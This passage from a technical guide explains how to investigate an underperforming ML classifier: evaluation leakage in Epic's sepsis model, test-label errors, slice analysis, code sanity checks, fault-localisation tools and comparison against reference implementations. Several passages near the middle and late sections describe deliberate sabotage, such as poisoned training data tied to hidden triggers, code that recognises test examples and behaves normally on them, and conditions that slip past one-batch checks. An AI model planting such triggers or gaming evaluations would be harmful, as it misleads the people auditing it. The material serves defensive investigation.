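Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, which is no use as a warning.

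Epic replied that the analysis had left out the tuning a hospital should do first and that the hospital had set a low alert threshold, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The threshold affects the number of alerts and missed cases, but it can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. A lack of local adjustments to the model itself might partly explain the low AUC.

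A later study of 77,000 Michigan patients tested Singh's explanation more directly by changing which predictions counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a late input can likewise move the cut-off back in steps and see where the score drops sharply.

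The second version of Epic's sepsis model does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

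Even these figures depend on how the test was designed. They are based on one result per visit. When every prediction over the whole stay was counted separately, AUC was only 0.72 to 0.83. Following Epic's advice, the team also ignored first-hour scores for patients without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Nothing suggests that anyone degraded the first version on purpose. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that his team disagreed with its definition of sepsis and its timing.

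### Auditing the test labels

A wrong label in the test set counts a right answer as a mistake. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores about 97%. With two categories, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would score 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 92.3%, if its errors are unrelated to the label errors. (The second term covers examples on which the classifier and the label are both wrong and therefore agree.)

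Label errors are common even in famous test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. That includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the dataset's 1,000 categories.

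Auditors also disagree with each other. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new annotations and 15.7% according to the earlier ones. Only 0.8% of labels are wrong in the test set of CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs from the previous section.

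Wrong test labels don't necessarily lower a classifier's score, because the classifier can learn to repeat the errors. Volkov and colleagues tested a strong image classifier called EVA-02 on the 48,114 images that show a valid category. The original labels are wrong for 4,150 of these, so a perfect classifier could match at most 91.4% of the labels. EVA-02 matched 91.33%, although it also made mistakes on about 3% of the images with correct labels. It must therefore have given the original label for at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabeled images. The new annotators may have erred on some of these, but the most likely explanation for the majority is that the training labels contain the same mistakes.

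A test drawn from faulty data has the same fault and can even make a repair look like a failure. If developers correct the training labels, the new classifier stops repeating the old errors and scores lower on a test that still contains them.

Software that looks for wrong labels has the same weakness. It usually trains a model on the data and flags the labels to which the model assigns a low probability. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 document images whose creators never defined the boundaries between categories. The same errors recur in the training, validation and test sets, so a model trained on them assigns a high probability to the wrong labels, and the software misses them. Only people working from written definitions could establish the error rate.

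An auditor can estimate an error rate near 8% to within two points by checking a random sample of about 740 labels, if the sample size is fixed in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which let the auditor look at the result after every label and stop as soon as it is precise enough. On 30,908 ImageNet labels, the best version needed a median of 1,394 checks for the same margin, nearly twice as many. An auditor who doesn't know the error rate beforehand may still prefer this method.

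The sample must be random, because checking only the classifier's mistakes is a good way to find wrong labels but greatly inflates the error rate. Guo found wrong labels on 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 got wrong and on 61% of those that all of 66 classifiers got wrong. A "hard" test set built from past mistakes will therefore contain many wrong labels unless someone reviews them first.

### Limiting reuse and sealing one set

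Each time developers use a test score to choose between versions, they favour the version that happens to suit the test examples, which is why this practice inflates results so much in the table above. Roth found that the gain from picking the best seed disappeared in datasets of 5,000 rows or more. Choosing among model configurations still raised the score at 100,000 rows, but by then the gain came from real differences between the configurations.

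Roth also cites a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues collected new ImageNet test images by the original method. Every classifier scored 11 to 14 points lower on them. Recht and colleagues favoured the explanation that the new images were slightly harder, but Roth takes the drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the old scores. Anyone who collects a fresh test set has to allow for a difference in difficulty, ideally by running an old, trusted classifier on both sets.

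The usual remedy is to make all choices on the validation set and log every use of the test set. Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015. With this method, the test set can be used more often because controlled noise is added to the answers, so repeated queries reveal little about individual examples.

For an investigation, it's best to also have a sealed set that the people who built the pipeline have never seen. Someone outside the team should collect it, have it labelled independently and run the classifier on it. That person keeps the individual answers, which the paired tests from the previous section require, and gives the team only the totals. Once the team has seen examples from the set or used its score to make a choice, the set is no longer sealed. Dividing it into four batches of 2,000 and opening one at a time makes it last longer. If the classifier runs on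 a supplier's servers, the supplier could record the inputs, so each batch is safe to use only once.

### Measuring slices

Overall accuracy can hide a severe failure on a small share of inputs. Suppose a slice makes up 2% of traffic and its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. Overall accuracy drops by 0.02 × 45 = 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance on a test of 2,000 examples. But about 40 of those examples come from the slice, and the classifier now gets 20 of them right instead of 38, which is far too large a drop to be due to chance.

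Useful slices usually come from information already recorded, such as the category, hospital, camera, language or date. Site made a large difference for the sepsis model. In the four-site study, the second version's AUC was 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Georgia. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

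Checking many slices produces false alarms. With 50 slices and a significance threshold of 0.05, an investigator should expect two or three to look worse by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of slices, which here gives 0.001, keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. If the investigator noticed a slice by reading through the errors, only new examples can confirm that the model does worse on it.

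Rare slices often need extra examples. A test with 500 examples from each of ten hospitals measures every hospital equally well, but its unweighted average is misleading if one hospital supplies half of the traffic. The overall accuracy is the sum of each hospital's accuracy multiplied by its share of traffic.

A change in the mix of inputs can also lower overall accuracy, even if the classifier hasn't changed. A classifier that gets 98% of printed forms right and 80% of handwritten ones scores 96.2% when a tenth of the forms are handwritten. If that share rises to three tenths, it scores 92.6%, although it reads both kinds as well as before. Unless each kind is scored separately, the drop looks like a fault in the classifier.

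### Testing expected behaviour

Some faults are easier to find by changing existing inputs than by collecting new ones. If a classifier sorts complaints by urgency, replacing "Emily" with "Mohammed" should not change its answer. An investigator can take 1,000 real complaints, swap the names and count how many answers change. This needs no labels, because it compares the classifier's answers before and after each swap.

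Other changes should alter the answer in a known direction. Adding a missed payment to a loan application should not make approval more likely. Mirroring a plain arrow should switch the answer between "left" and "right". A classifier with the mirroring bug Karpathy described will often fail this test.

The expectation has to be right for the task. A name should not affect urgency, but it may be legitimate evidence for a classifier that identifies the language of a text. Passing is weak evidence by itself, since a broken classifier that calls everything urgent would pass the name test. These tests only make sense alongside a measurement of accuracy.

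### Reading the pattern

Taken together, the results narrow down where to look next.

| Pattern | Honest causes | Deliberate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Good on the old test, poor on fresh data | Leakage, overuse of the test set, changed inputs | Someone trained on the test examples, or made the classifier behave well on them |
| Poor everywhere | A training bug, a bad setting, damaged weights | Someone changed a setting or the weights, or delivered the worst of many training runs |
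| Poor on one slice | Few training examples, one careless annotator, a fault in one camera's image processing | Someone poisoned the training data for that slice, or added a rule that affects only those inputs |

When a classifier scores poorly only on fresh data, the investigator should first test it on fresh examples that resemble the old ones, from the same sites and kind of equipment. If accuracy recovers, the inputs have changed. If it stays low, the old score was probably too high, and the investigator should run the leakage checks next.

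A classifier that does badly everywhere more likely has a fault in something that all inputs share, so the training code and settings are the first things to check. Accuracy on the training examples also helps locate the fault. If it is low too, the classifier never learned the task properly. If it is high, the fault may be in what the classifier learned, or in a difference between how the training and test programs prepare their inputs.

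Most classifiers have some weak slices, because ordinary datasets are uneven. A weak slice still looks more suspicious than a general decline, because someone who wants to harm a particular group or let a particular kind of spam through would produce one. When the weakness appeared is better evidence than the weakness itself. If the old version did equally badly on the slice, the cause is probably a long-standing shortage of data. If the slice failed between two releases while everything else stayed the same, the investigator has a short list of changes to examine.

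When the weak slice is a category, the test should include the other categories too. A spam filter that has become more cautious will miss more spam and block fewer real messages. It may still distinguish spam from real messages as well as before, and adjusting its threshold could restore the old balance. A test with only one category can't reveal this, and a well-known test of GPT-4 on prime numbers had that flaw.

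### Rare failures and people who know the test

Some failures are too rare for an ordinary test set to catch. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, the probability that none of n random examples triggers it is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. A 95% chance of including it at least once therefore takes about 30,000 examples. Even then, a single failure would be hard to notice, because a classifier that is normally wrong 5% of the time will also make about 1,500 ordinary mistakes on that test.

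Adding random examples is therefore an inefficient way to look for rare faults. It is more efficient to guess what triggers the fault and collect or construct inputs of that kind, as the behaviour tests do. User complaints can suggest triggers, because a fault that affects one input in 10,000 would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million inputs daily.

Guessing which inputs will expose a fault works less well when someone planted the fault deliberately. An attacker who poisons the training data can tie the bad behaviour to a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small sticker in the corner of an image, that ordinary test examples are unlikely to contain. A sealed test set doesn't help, because the person who collected it doesn't know the trigger either.

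Deliberate degradation is easier to hide for someone who can read the test set. They can degrade the classifier only on a slice of inputs that the set leaves out, or add code that recognises the test examples and treats them normally. Keeping the test set secret helps, especially if its examples come from live traffic and reach the classifier by the same route as real inputs. If a separate program runs the tests, whoever controls the classifier can tell a test from real use without recognising the examples.

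## Checking the training and prediction code

When a classifier does badly on every kind of input, the code and settings are the first things to check. If the team keeps a record of changes, the quickest check is to read every change since the last good version. If those changes don't explain the problem, a few small tests can check the code directly. Most of the tests below come from Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. They take little time because they need only a few examples or a simple extra training run.

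### The loss before training

A network with random starting weights has no information about the categories, so it should give them all roughly equal probability. With C categories, the average loss before training should therefore be about −ln(1/C), which is 0.69 for two categories, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for 1,000.

A much higher loss means the network gives wrong classes high probability before training. The starting weights may be too large, or the code may feed in pixel values from 0 to 255 without rescaling them. A loss of 6.91 on a ten-category task suggests the network has 1,000 outputs, perhaps because the developer copied an ImageNet design and forgot to change the last layer. A much lower loss may mean the code averages the loss incorrectly.

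The expected starting loss changes if the developer initializes the network to predict the known category frequencies. If one example in ten is positive and the network initially gives every example a 10% chance of being positive, the expected loss is −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9), or 0.33. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, ran a library of automatic checks on 103 healthy models and found that some widely used ones have an unexpected starting loss because their initial outputs are overconfident. The library reports this as a warning, not a failure.

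### Memorising a handful of examples

Next, the developer trains the network on a single small batch, a group of perhaps only two examples that the network processes together, until it has memorised them. The loss should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, and the network is large enough to memorise the batch, there is a bug somewhere between the inputs and the weight updates.

Applying softmax twice is a common mistake that passes the first check but fails this one. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and many loss functions apply it automatically. If the developer has also put it at the end of the network, the second softmax receives only numbers between 0 and 1. With ten categories, the highest probability it can then return is e/(e + 9), or about 0.23. The loss starts near 2.30, as it should, but can't fall below about 1.46, the negative natural log of that probability.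 The classifier may still be fairly accurate, because the second softmax doesn't change which category has the highest score.

A network can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones, so this check doesn't show that the labels match the inputs.

### Blank inputs

The developer can also train a second copy of the network with every input set to zero. That copy can learn only how common each category is. If 90% of emails are legitimate, it will call them all legitimate and score 90%.

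The real model should do clearly better than a model that receives only blank images. If it also scores 90%, useful information may not be reaching the network, for example because the code replaces every file it can't find with a blank image. The task may also be too hard for the data available. A partial fault can easily go undetected, since a model that receives half of its images blank will still beat one that receives only blanks.

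### Looking at what enters the network

The code may crop, resize, rescale or mirror an image after loading it from disk and before passing it to the network. Karpathy recommends displaying the data on the line of code just before the network receives it, by turning the array of numbers (the tensor) back into a picture or text and printing the label beside it. He says this has exposed problems more often than he can count.

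In a working system, the pictures are recognisable and the labels fit them. A faulty one might show a mirrored arrow with its old label, a crop that cuts off the tumour, or a long complaint that ends after the first sentence. The original files would not show these faults. A person will look at only a limited number of examples, so they may miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of examples, someone who views 50 at random has a 61% chance of missing it.

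### Examples that affect each other

A prediction should not depend on which other examples are in the same batch, but a small mistake in rearranging an array can break this rule. Suppose an array holds two three-word sentences, (a b c) and (d e f), one per row. The next layer expects one sentence per column, so the code should swap rows and columns, giving the rows (a d), (b e) and (c f). Reshaping the array instead would produce the same size but keep the entries in their original order, giving the rows (a b), (c d) and (e f). The first column would then be a, c, e, which mixes the two sentences.

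The developer can detect this bug with gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. The developer adds up the network's outputs for one example, say the third, and computes the gradient of that sum with respect to every input in the batch. The gradient should be zero for every example except the third. According to Karpathy, a network with this bug typically still trains reasonably well because it learns to ignore the other examples.

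Text enters a network as whole numbers that stand for words, so a program can't directly compute a gradient with respect to it. Gwardys instead replaces one example with a copy of another and checks that the outputs for the rest of the batch stay the same. This check exposed a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the popular timm library, whose predictions depended on the other images in the batch.

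### The same treatment in training and in use

Some parts of a network are supposed to work differently in training and in prediction. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training only. Batch normalisation rescales values using averages from the current batch during training and stored averages during prediction. The developer has to switch the network to prediction mode, and forgetting to do so produces no error message.

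To check whether dropout is still on, the developer runs the same input twice in the live system. The two answers should be identical apart from rounding, but they will usually differ if dropout is on. The developer also runs the test for mixed examples in prediction mode, because batch normalisation mixes examples by design during training. The developer checks the starting loss in training mode because, as Gwardys points out, an untrained network's stored averages can inflate the scores of a deep network.

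The training and prediction programs should prepare inputs the same way, except for random changes such as mirroring. The investigator can run one raw file through both programs, with those changes turned off, and subtract one resulting array from the other. Any difference larger than rounding error is a mismatch. The same comparison is useful when a developer starts from someone else's trained weights. Karpathy gives the example of a developer who forgets to subtract the average value that the original developers subtracted from their inputs.

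### How many bugs the quick checks catch

Gwardys packaged 18 such checks in a library that runs them all on a single batch with one command, typically in about a second. He planted 17 kinds of silent bug in the 103 healthy models and improved the library in response to the results. For a fairer test, he then stopped changing it and ran it on 191 models of types he had not tried it on before. It detected 78% of the bugs planted in these models, compared with 40% for the checks in an older library and 48% for a tool that monitors training.

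The results on real bugs were much worse. Only 3 of 28 reproduced bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and 3 of the 18 errors released with TrainCheck, a research tool that learns rules from training runs known to be good, were of a kind that the library could detect. The counts are low because the library checks one model and one batch before training starts, and most real bugs lie elsewhere. Gwardys reports that TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real errors, but it needs a trusted run to learn from.

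### Tools that try to name the fault

Other tools go further and try to say which part of the program is wrong. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, tested four of them:

- DeepDiagnosis watches the loss, weights, gradients and layer outputs during training. It applies fixed rules to spot problems such as weights that never change or a loss that doesn't fall.
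- UMLAUT combines similar monitoring with checks of the network's design and settings.
- Neuralint doesn't train the network at all. It checks the program's structure against 23 rules.
- DeepFD trains the network 20 times, summarises the runs in 160 measurements, and passes these to classifiers that have learned from programs with planted faults. It can name five kinds of fault, including a wrong learning rate and a wrong loss function.

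The test covered 22 faulty programs. Thirteen had one planted fault each. The other nine had real faults, often several, and were the only programs in a collection of 58 that researchers could reliably reproduce. For each program, the team compared each tool's list of suspected faults with a known fix. Recall is the share of true faults that appear on the list, and precision is the share of listed faults that are true. DeepFD had the best average recall, at 0.31, and Neuralint had the best average precision, at 0.23.

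Even 0.31 may overstate how well DeepFD works. Nine of the planted faults were of the five kinds it can report. For these nine, it listed three kinds on average, and the list included the right one four times. Picking the same number of kinds at random would have included the right one 5.4 times on average. Nine cases are too few to show that DeepFD is worse than guessing, but they don't suggest that it is better.

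UMLAUT recommended softmax for the last layer in 20 of the 22 programs, although that layer already used softmax in 73% of those cases. Humbatova and colleagues left this advice out of the scores.

### Why a successful repair doesn't prove the cause

A single known fix may be too strict a standard, because changing something else might work just as well. Humbatova and colleagues therefore searched for alternatives. Starting from each faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, trained every variant ten times, and kept building on the best ones for up to 48 hours. They counted a variant as an equivalent fix if, on average, it performed at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 such fixes for each planted fault and 28 for each real one, ranging from none for four of the programs to 291 for one that reads handwritten digits.

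When these fixes also counted as right answers, DeepFD's reported recall rose to 0.61 and its precision to 0.41, though the figures for individual programs give an average precision of 0.37. Part of the gain in recall is automatic, because the team scored each tool against whichever fix gave it the highest recall. A tool that guesses would also do better as the list of accepted answers grows.

The equivalent fixes matter more to an investigator than the tools' scores do. Suppose someone has cut the learning rate to a tenth of its proper value, so training ends while the classifier is still improving. Restoring the rate would solve the problem, but training for much longer might solve it too. If an investigator tries longer training first and the accuracy recovers, they may conclude that the training was too short, leave the altered learning rate in the code, and never ask who changed it.

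Changing a setting can restore accuracy even if the old setting didn't cause the failure. To establish the cause, the investigator needs to know what the settings were when the classifier last worked, and should check that putting the suspect value into that version causes the same loss of accuracy.

### Asking a language model

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, to list possible faults in the same 22 programs. They gave it the code and a short description of the task, but no data from training runs.

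| Tool | Recall, one known fix | Precision, one known fix | Recall, equivalent fixes | Precision, equivalent fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 did far better than the older tools, partly because it listed an average of 6.5 possible problems per answer. Some of these were only general advice. When scored against the single known fix, it found every planted fault but only 62% of the real ones. The programs with real faults came from public Stack Overflow posts, which may have been in GPT-4's training data. That would be a form of leakage, and GPT-4 could score lower on a company's private code.

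Newer language models may well do better, but a list of six suspected causes would still need to be checked. In the same study, Kim and colleagues also found that trying random settings often worked better than AutoTrainer, a tool that diagnoses a training problem and then applies a matching remedy, so a repair can succeed without a diagnosis.

Tools that learn from past training runs can also perform poorly on programs they have never seen, and those are the programs a team that buys such a tool will normally use it on. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, planted faults in 38 programs, recorded 5,542 training runs, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of four kinds of fault each run contained. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) was 0.47 when its training data included other runs of the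 same program. On programs it had never seen, it was 0.28, and guessing would give 0.25. The classifier had largely learned to recognise the programs.

### Bugs in the libraries themselves

A bug in a library can mislead an investigator even when the developer's own code is correct. Tambon and colleagues reproduced 77 silent bugs in Keras and TensorFlow, all since fixed. In one case, the user set the learning rate to zero during training, which should have stopped all learning, but a weight fell from 0.90 to 0.005 over the next ten steps.

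Another bug affected the measurement but not the model. Keras averaged the loss over batches without allowing for a smaller last batch. If the first batch had two examples with an average loss of 10 and the second had one example with a loss of 9, Keras reported (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5, when the true average was (2 × 10 + 9)/3 = 9.67. Recalculating the loss or accuracy from the individual predictions, with a few lines of independent code, exposes this kind of error.

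More recently, researchers have tried to find such bugs before users do. Zhang and colleagues found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch with a tool that starts from a bug developers have already fixed. A language model extracts the function that failed, the conditions that triggered the failure and the rule that revealed it. The tool then looks for functions that do similar jobs, and the model writes a matching test for each. The team also found 48 crashes this way, including 23 in two other libraries, where they looked only for crashes.

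When Zhang and colleagues simply asked the language model whether an alarm from one of its own tests pointed to a real bug, only 31% of the alarms it accepted were real, compared with 28% of all alarms. To improve on this, they had to make the model compare each alarm with the original bug report and a log of what the program had done.

Compilers, which rewrite a network's operations into faster code, are another source of silent bugs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) argues that researchers have given compilers much less attention than libraries and users' own programs. An investigator can turn the compiler off and run the same weights on the same inputs. The predictions should match the compiled model's, apart from rounding.

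Programs that spread training over many processors are especially hard to check by eye. According to *TTrace* (2025), a program with a silent bug can produce loss and gradient-size curves that look much like a correct program's. The paper proposes comparing the values inside the network with those from a trusted version of the program.

### Faults that pass every check

All of these checks work best on gross faults. Suppose the learning rate is 0.03 and a rate of 0.1 would have given one more point of accuracy. The model will still pass every check, because the starting loss doesn't depend on the learning rate and the network will still memorise two examples, beat a model with blank inputs and keep the examples in a batch separate.

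There is no evidence that the fault-naming tools can do better on mild faults. When Kim and colleagues chose the planted faults for classifiers, they discarded any that lowered accuracy by less than 15 percentage points. The scores in the table are therefore weak evidence of how well the tools work on a shortfall of one or two points.

The checks also don't distinguish a mistaken line from a malicious one, and someone who knows them can write code that passes. A line that changes some labels only after the thousandth batch, or lowers the learning rate only when the program loads the full dataset, will never run in a test that uses one batch. To find such code, someone has to read it and ask why each condition is there. A condition like that is harder to explain as a slip than a wrong number is, but it may be left over from an old experiment, and the code alone may not show whether it is.

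## Comparing with a reference implementation

If the quick checks find nothing, the investigator can compare the suspect program with a reference implementation, a version that is already trusted. The fastest comparison is to load the same weights into both programs, give them the same inputs, and check that the outputs match, which takes minutes. Training both programs by the same recipe and comparing their learning curves takes several training runs. If nobody trusts the existing code, a second developer can rewrite the program from its description and check whether the new version reaches the same accuracy, which may take weeks.

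### Same weights, same inputs

Suppose a team moves an image classifier to a new program without changing the weights, and its accuracy falls. The investigator saves 32 images as one array, at the point where they enter the network, and runs that array through the old program and the new one. Some category scores differ by as much as 1.2, far more than rounding could explain. The investigator then records the output of every layer in both programs and finds the largest difference at each. The numbers here are invented:

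| Layer | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| First normalisation | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sixth convolution | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sixth normalisation | 2 × 10⁻¹ |
| Seventh convolution | 5 × 10⁻¹ |
| Final scores | 1.2 |

The first large difference is at the sixth normalisation layer. The later layers differ too, but they would even if they worked correctly, because they receive different inputs.

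A batch-normalisation layer calculates

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where x is an input value, μ and σ² are the mean and variance (stored ones in prediction mode, the current batch's in training mode), γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Say γ is 1, β is 0, the stored mean is 0.50 and the stored standard deviation is 1.00, while this batch has a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 1.05. For an input of 1.50, the old program gives 1.00 and the new one gives 0.84. A gap of that size could mean that the new program left the layer in training mode.

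To test this, the investigator runs one of the images again in a batch with 31 different images. The layer's output for that image changes, which would not happen in prediction mode. In the code, one line switches the whole network to prediction mode, but a later line, left over from an experiment that retrained only this layer, switches the layer back to training mode. When the investigator removes the later line, the differences fall to about 10⁻⁶ throughout the network.

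A normalisation layer in training mode usually updates its stored averages with every batch it receives, even when nobody is training the network. The investigator should copy the model before the first test, because each test changes it.

### Setting a tolerance

Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues shuffled lists of random numbers and added them up again in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The sum of 10,000 numbers changed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the sum of a million by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Some tests for CP2K, a quantum-mechanics simulation program, allow a difference of only 10⁻¹⁴, so a correct program could fail them.

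Neural networks usually compute in single precision, which has about seven significant digits, or in a lower precision. Single-precision numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so differences of 10⁻⁶ from the reference are normal after a layer has added up hundreds of products. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, numbers near 1 are almost 0.01 apart, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would be far too strict.

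A common rule accepts two values a and b as equal if

|a − b| ≤ t_abs + t_rel × |b|.

The relative part allows large values to differ by more, and the absolute part sets the tolerance near zero. With t_abs = 10⁻⁵ and t_rel = 10⁻⁴, the rule accepts 50.004 against 50, but not 0.004 against 0.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues compare whole arrays with two other measures, the average relative difference and the share of elements that differ at all. These work for repeated runs of one program but are awkward for comparing two machines. Many layers output exact zeros, so the first measure would require dividing by zero. The second may be close to 100% for two healthy machines, since almost every element can differ in its last digit.

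Measuring the tolerance is safer than guessing it. The investigator runs the reference alone on both machines, with several batch sizes, and notes the largest difference at each layer. Ten times that difference is a reasonable starting limit. Using the average difference plus a few standard deviations is riskier, because it assumes the differences follow a bell curve. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that differences on graphics processors followed a bell curve with one method of adding numbers but not with another. They also found that the largest relative difference for sums of positive numbers grew with the square root of the number of terms. A layer that adds up 100 times as many products may therefore need a tolerance ten times as large.

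A planted fault (a defect deliberately added to a copy of the system) shows whether the limit is too loose. The constant ε in the formula above is a good candidate because its default is 0.00001 in PyTorch and 0.001 in Keras, and a developer who moves a model between them can easily miss the difference. The mistake changes the normalised value by only 0.05% when the variance is 1, but by almost 5% when the variance is 0.01.

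When a difference is close to the limit, the investigator can repeat the comparison in double precision. Rounding differences should shrink by a factor of several hundred million, while the effect of a wrong ε stays the same.

Comparing the predicted categories provides another check. If rounding moves each score by at most 0.00001, it can change the predicted category only for an image whose top two scores are within 0.00002 of each other. If an image with a larger gap changes category, something other than rounding is responsible.

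### Image loading and backends

The comparison above started from a saved array, so it can't detect a fault in how either program loads its images. If the outputs match but the accuracies still differ, the investigator should repeat the comparison from the original files.

JPEG decoders differ in how they round and in how they fill in colour detail, which the format often stores at a lower resolution. These differences usually have slight effects. The choice of resizing method can change an image much more. Suppose a program halves the width of a row of alternating black and white pixels, with values 0, 255, 0, 255. Keeping every second pixel gives 0, 0, while averaging each pair gives 127.5, 127.5. If the training images were resized by averaging but the images in use are resized by dropping pixels, the network receives black where it was trained on grey.

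The backend, the library that carries out a network's calculations, can also cause a mismatch. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) notes that PyTorch and TensorFlow treat asymmetric padding differently, which makes it harder to move weights between them. Padding adds zeros around an image so that a filter can cover the edges. For a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time along a row of 224, TensorFlow's automatic setting adds one zero on the right, so the filter starts on pixels 1 to 3. The usual PyTorch setting adds a zero at each end, so the filter starts on a zero and pixels 1 and 2. Both produce 112 values without reporting an error, but every filter position differs by one pixel.

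Differential testing tools find such mismatches by running the same model in two systems and looking for disagreements. *CRADLE* (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) compared trained models on three backends for Keras and flagged the layers where the disagreement rose sharply, much as in the example above. It found 12 bugs and 104 distinct inconsistencies. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2022) compares a model on a phone or other small device with a reference pipeline. The paper reports that fixing the faults this exposed, including mistakes in preparing the inputs, improved model performance by up to 30%.

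That 30% is a maximum, and a typical mismatch may reduce accuracy far less. To measure the loss from a particular mismatch, the investigator can run the whole test set through both pipelines with the same weights and apply McNemar's test to the answers.

### Same recipe, same learning curve

Matching outputs don't show that the training code is correct. To check that code, the investigator trains a model with each program, using the same recipe, and plots accuracy against the amount of training. The suspect program's curve should stay within the run-to-run variation of the reference, though the two curves won't coincide.

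MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the engineering consortium MLCommons, is a useful example of this kind of comparison. Companies compete to train a model to a given accuracy in the least time. The competition is fair only if they all train the same model, so each benchmark has a reference implementation that defines that model.

A model's name is not enough to define it. According to Mattson and colleagues, the image classifier ResNet-50 exists in at least five versions. The MLPerf reference specifies one of them, including which filters shrink the image, along with the starting weights, the training schedule and the random changes to the training images. In MLPerf's closed division, competitors may rewrite the program for their own hardware, but it must stay mathematically equivalent to the reference. They may change only certain settings, such as the batch size and the learning-rate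 schedule.

Even "momentum", a standard way to smooth the weight updates, refers to two different formulas. If w is a weight, g its gradient, η the learning rate and α the share of the previous movement that carries over, the Caffe framework calculates

m ← αm + ηg, w ← w − m,

while PyTorch and TensorFlow calculate

m ← αm + g, w ← w − ηm.

The PyTorch and Caffe momentum formulas are equivalent until the learning rate changes. Suppose the momentum coefficient α is 0.9, the gradient stays at 1, and the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01 after a long period of training. Before the drop, both formulas move the weight by 1.0 per step. Afterwards, the PyTorch version immediately moves it by 0.1 per step, while the Caffe version moves it by 0.91 at the first step and takes 21 steps to get below 0.2. Mattson and colleagues write that the difference is often tiny but can hinder training with large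 batches.

Training recipes transfer fairly well between machines of similar scale. In MLPerf's first two rounds, competitors could borrow each other's settings and resubmit during the review period, and several improved their results this way. Some borrowed settings worked across different processors, number formats and software. So if a recipe works in the reference but fails in the suspect program at a similar scale, a difference in hardware is a weak explanation for the failure.

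#### Accuracy targets and convergence checks

MLCommons' *Contributing* tells designers of a new reference to train it with roughly 10 to 100 random seeds, and every run must reach the proposed accuracy target. The target should be just past the bend in the learning curve. Before the bend, accuracy rises quickly and unevenly. Much further on, the curve is so flat that a tiny difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in training time. The ResNet-50 target rose from 74.9% in the first round to 75.9% in the second, and was still 75.9% in version 4.1, the last to include that model, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

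Designers also record how much training the reference needs to reach the target, for at least three batch sizes and with at least twice as many seeds as competitors must run. These records, called reference convergence points, limit how quickly a competitor's program may learn. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction*, which describes the version 3.0 rules, says that a valid entry must not need fewer passes through the data than the reference. An entry that learns faster from the same recipe may not be following it. MLCommons adjusts the times of such results to the expected number of passes.

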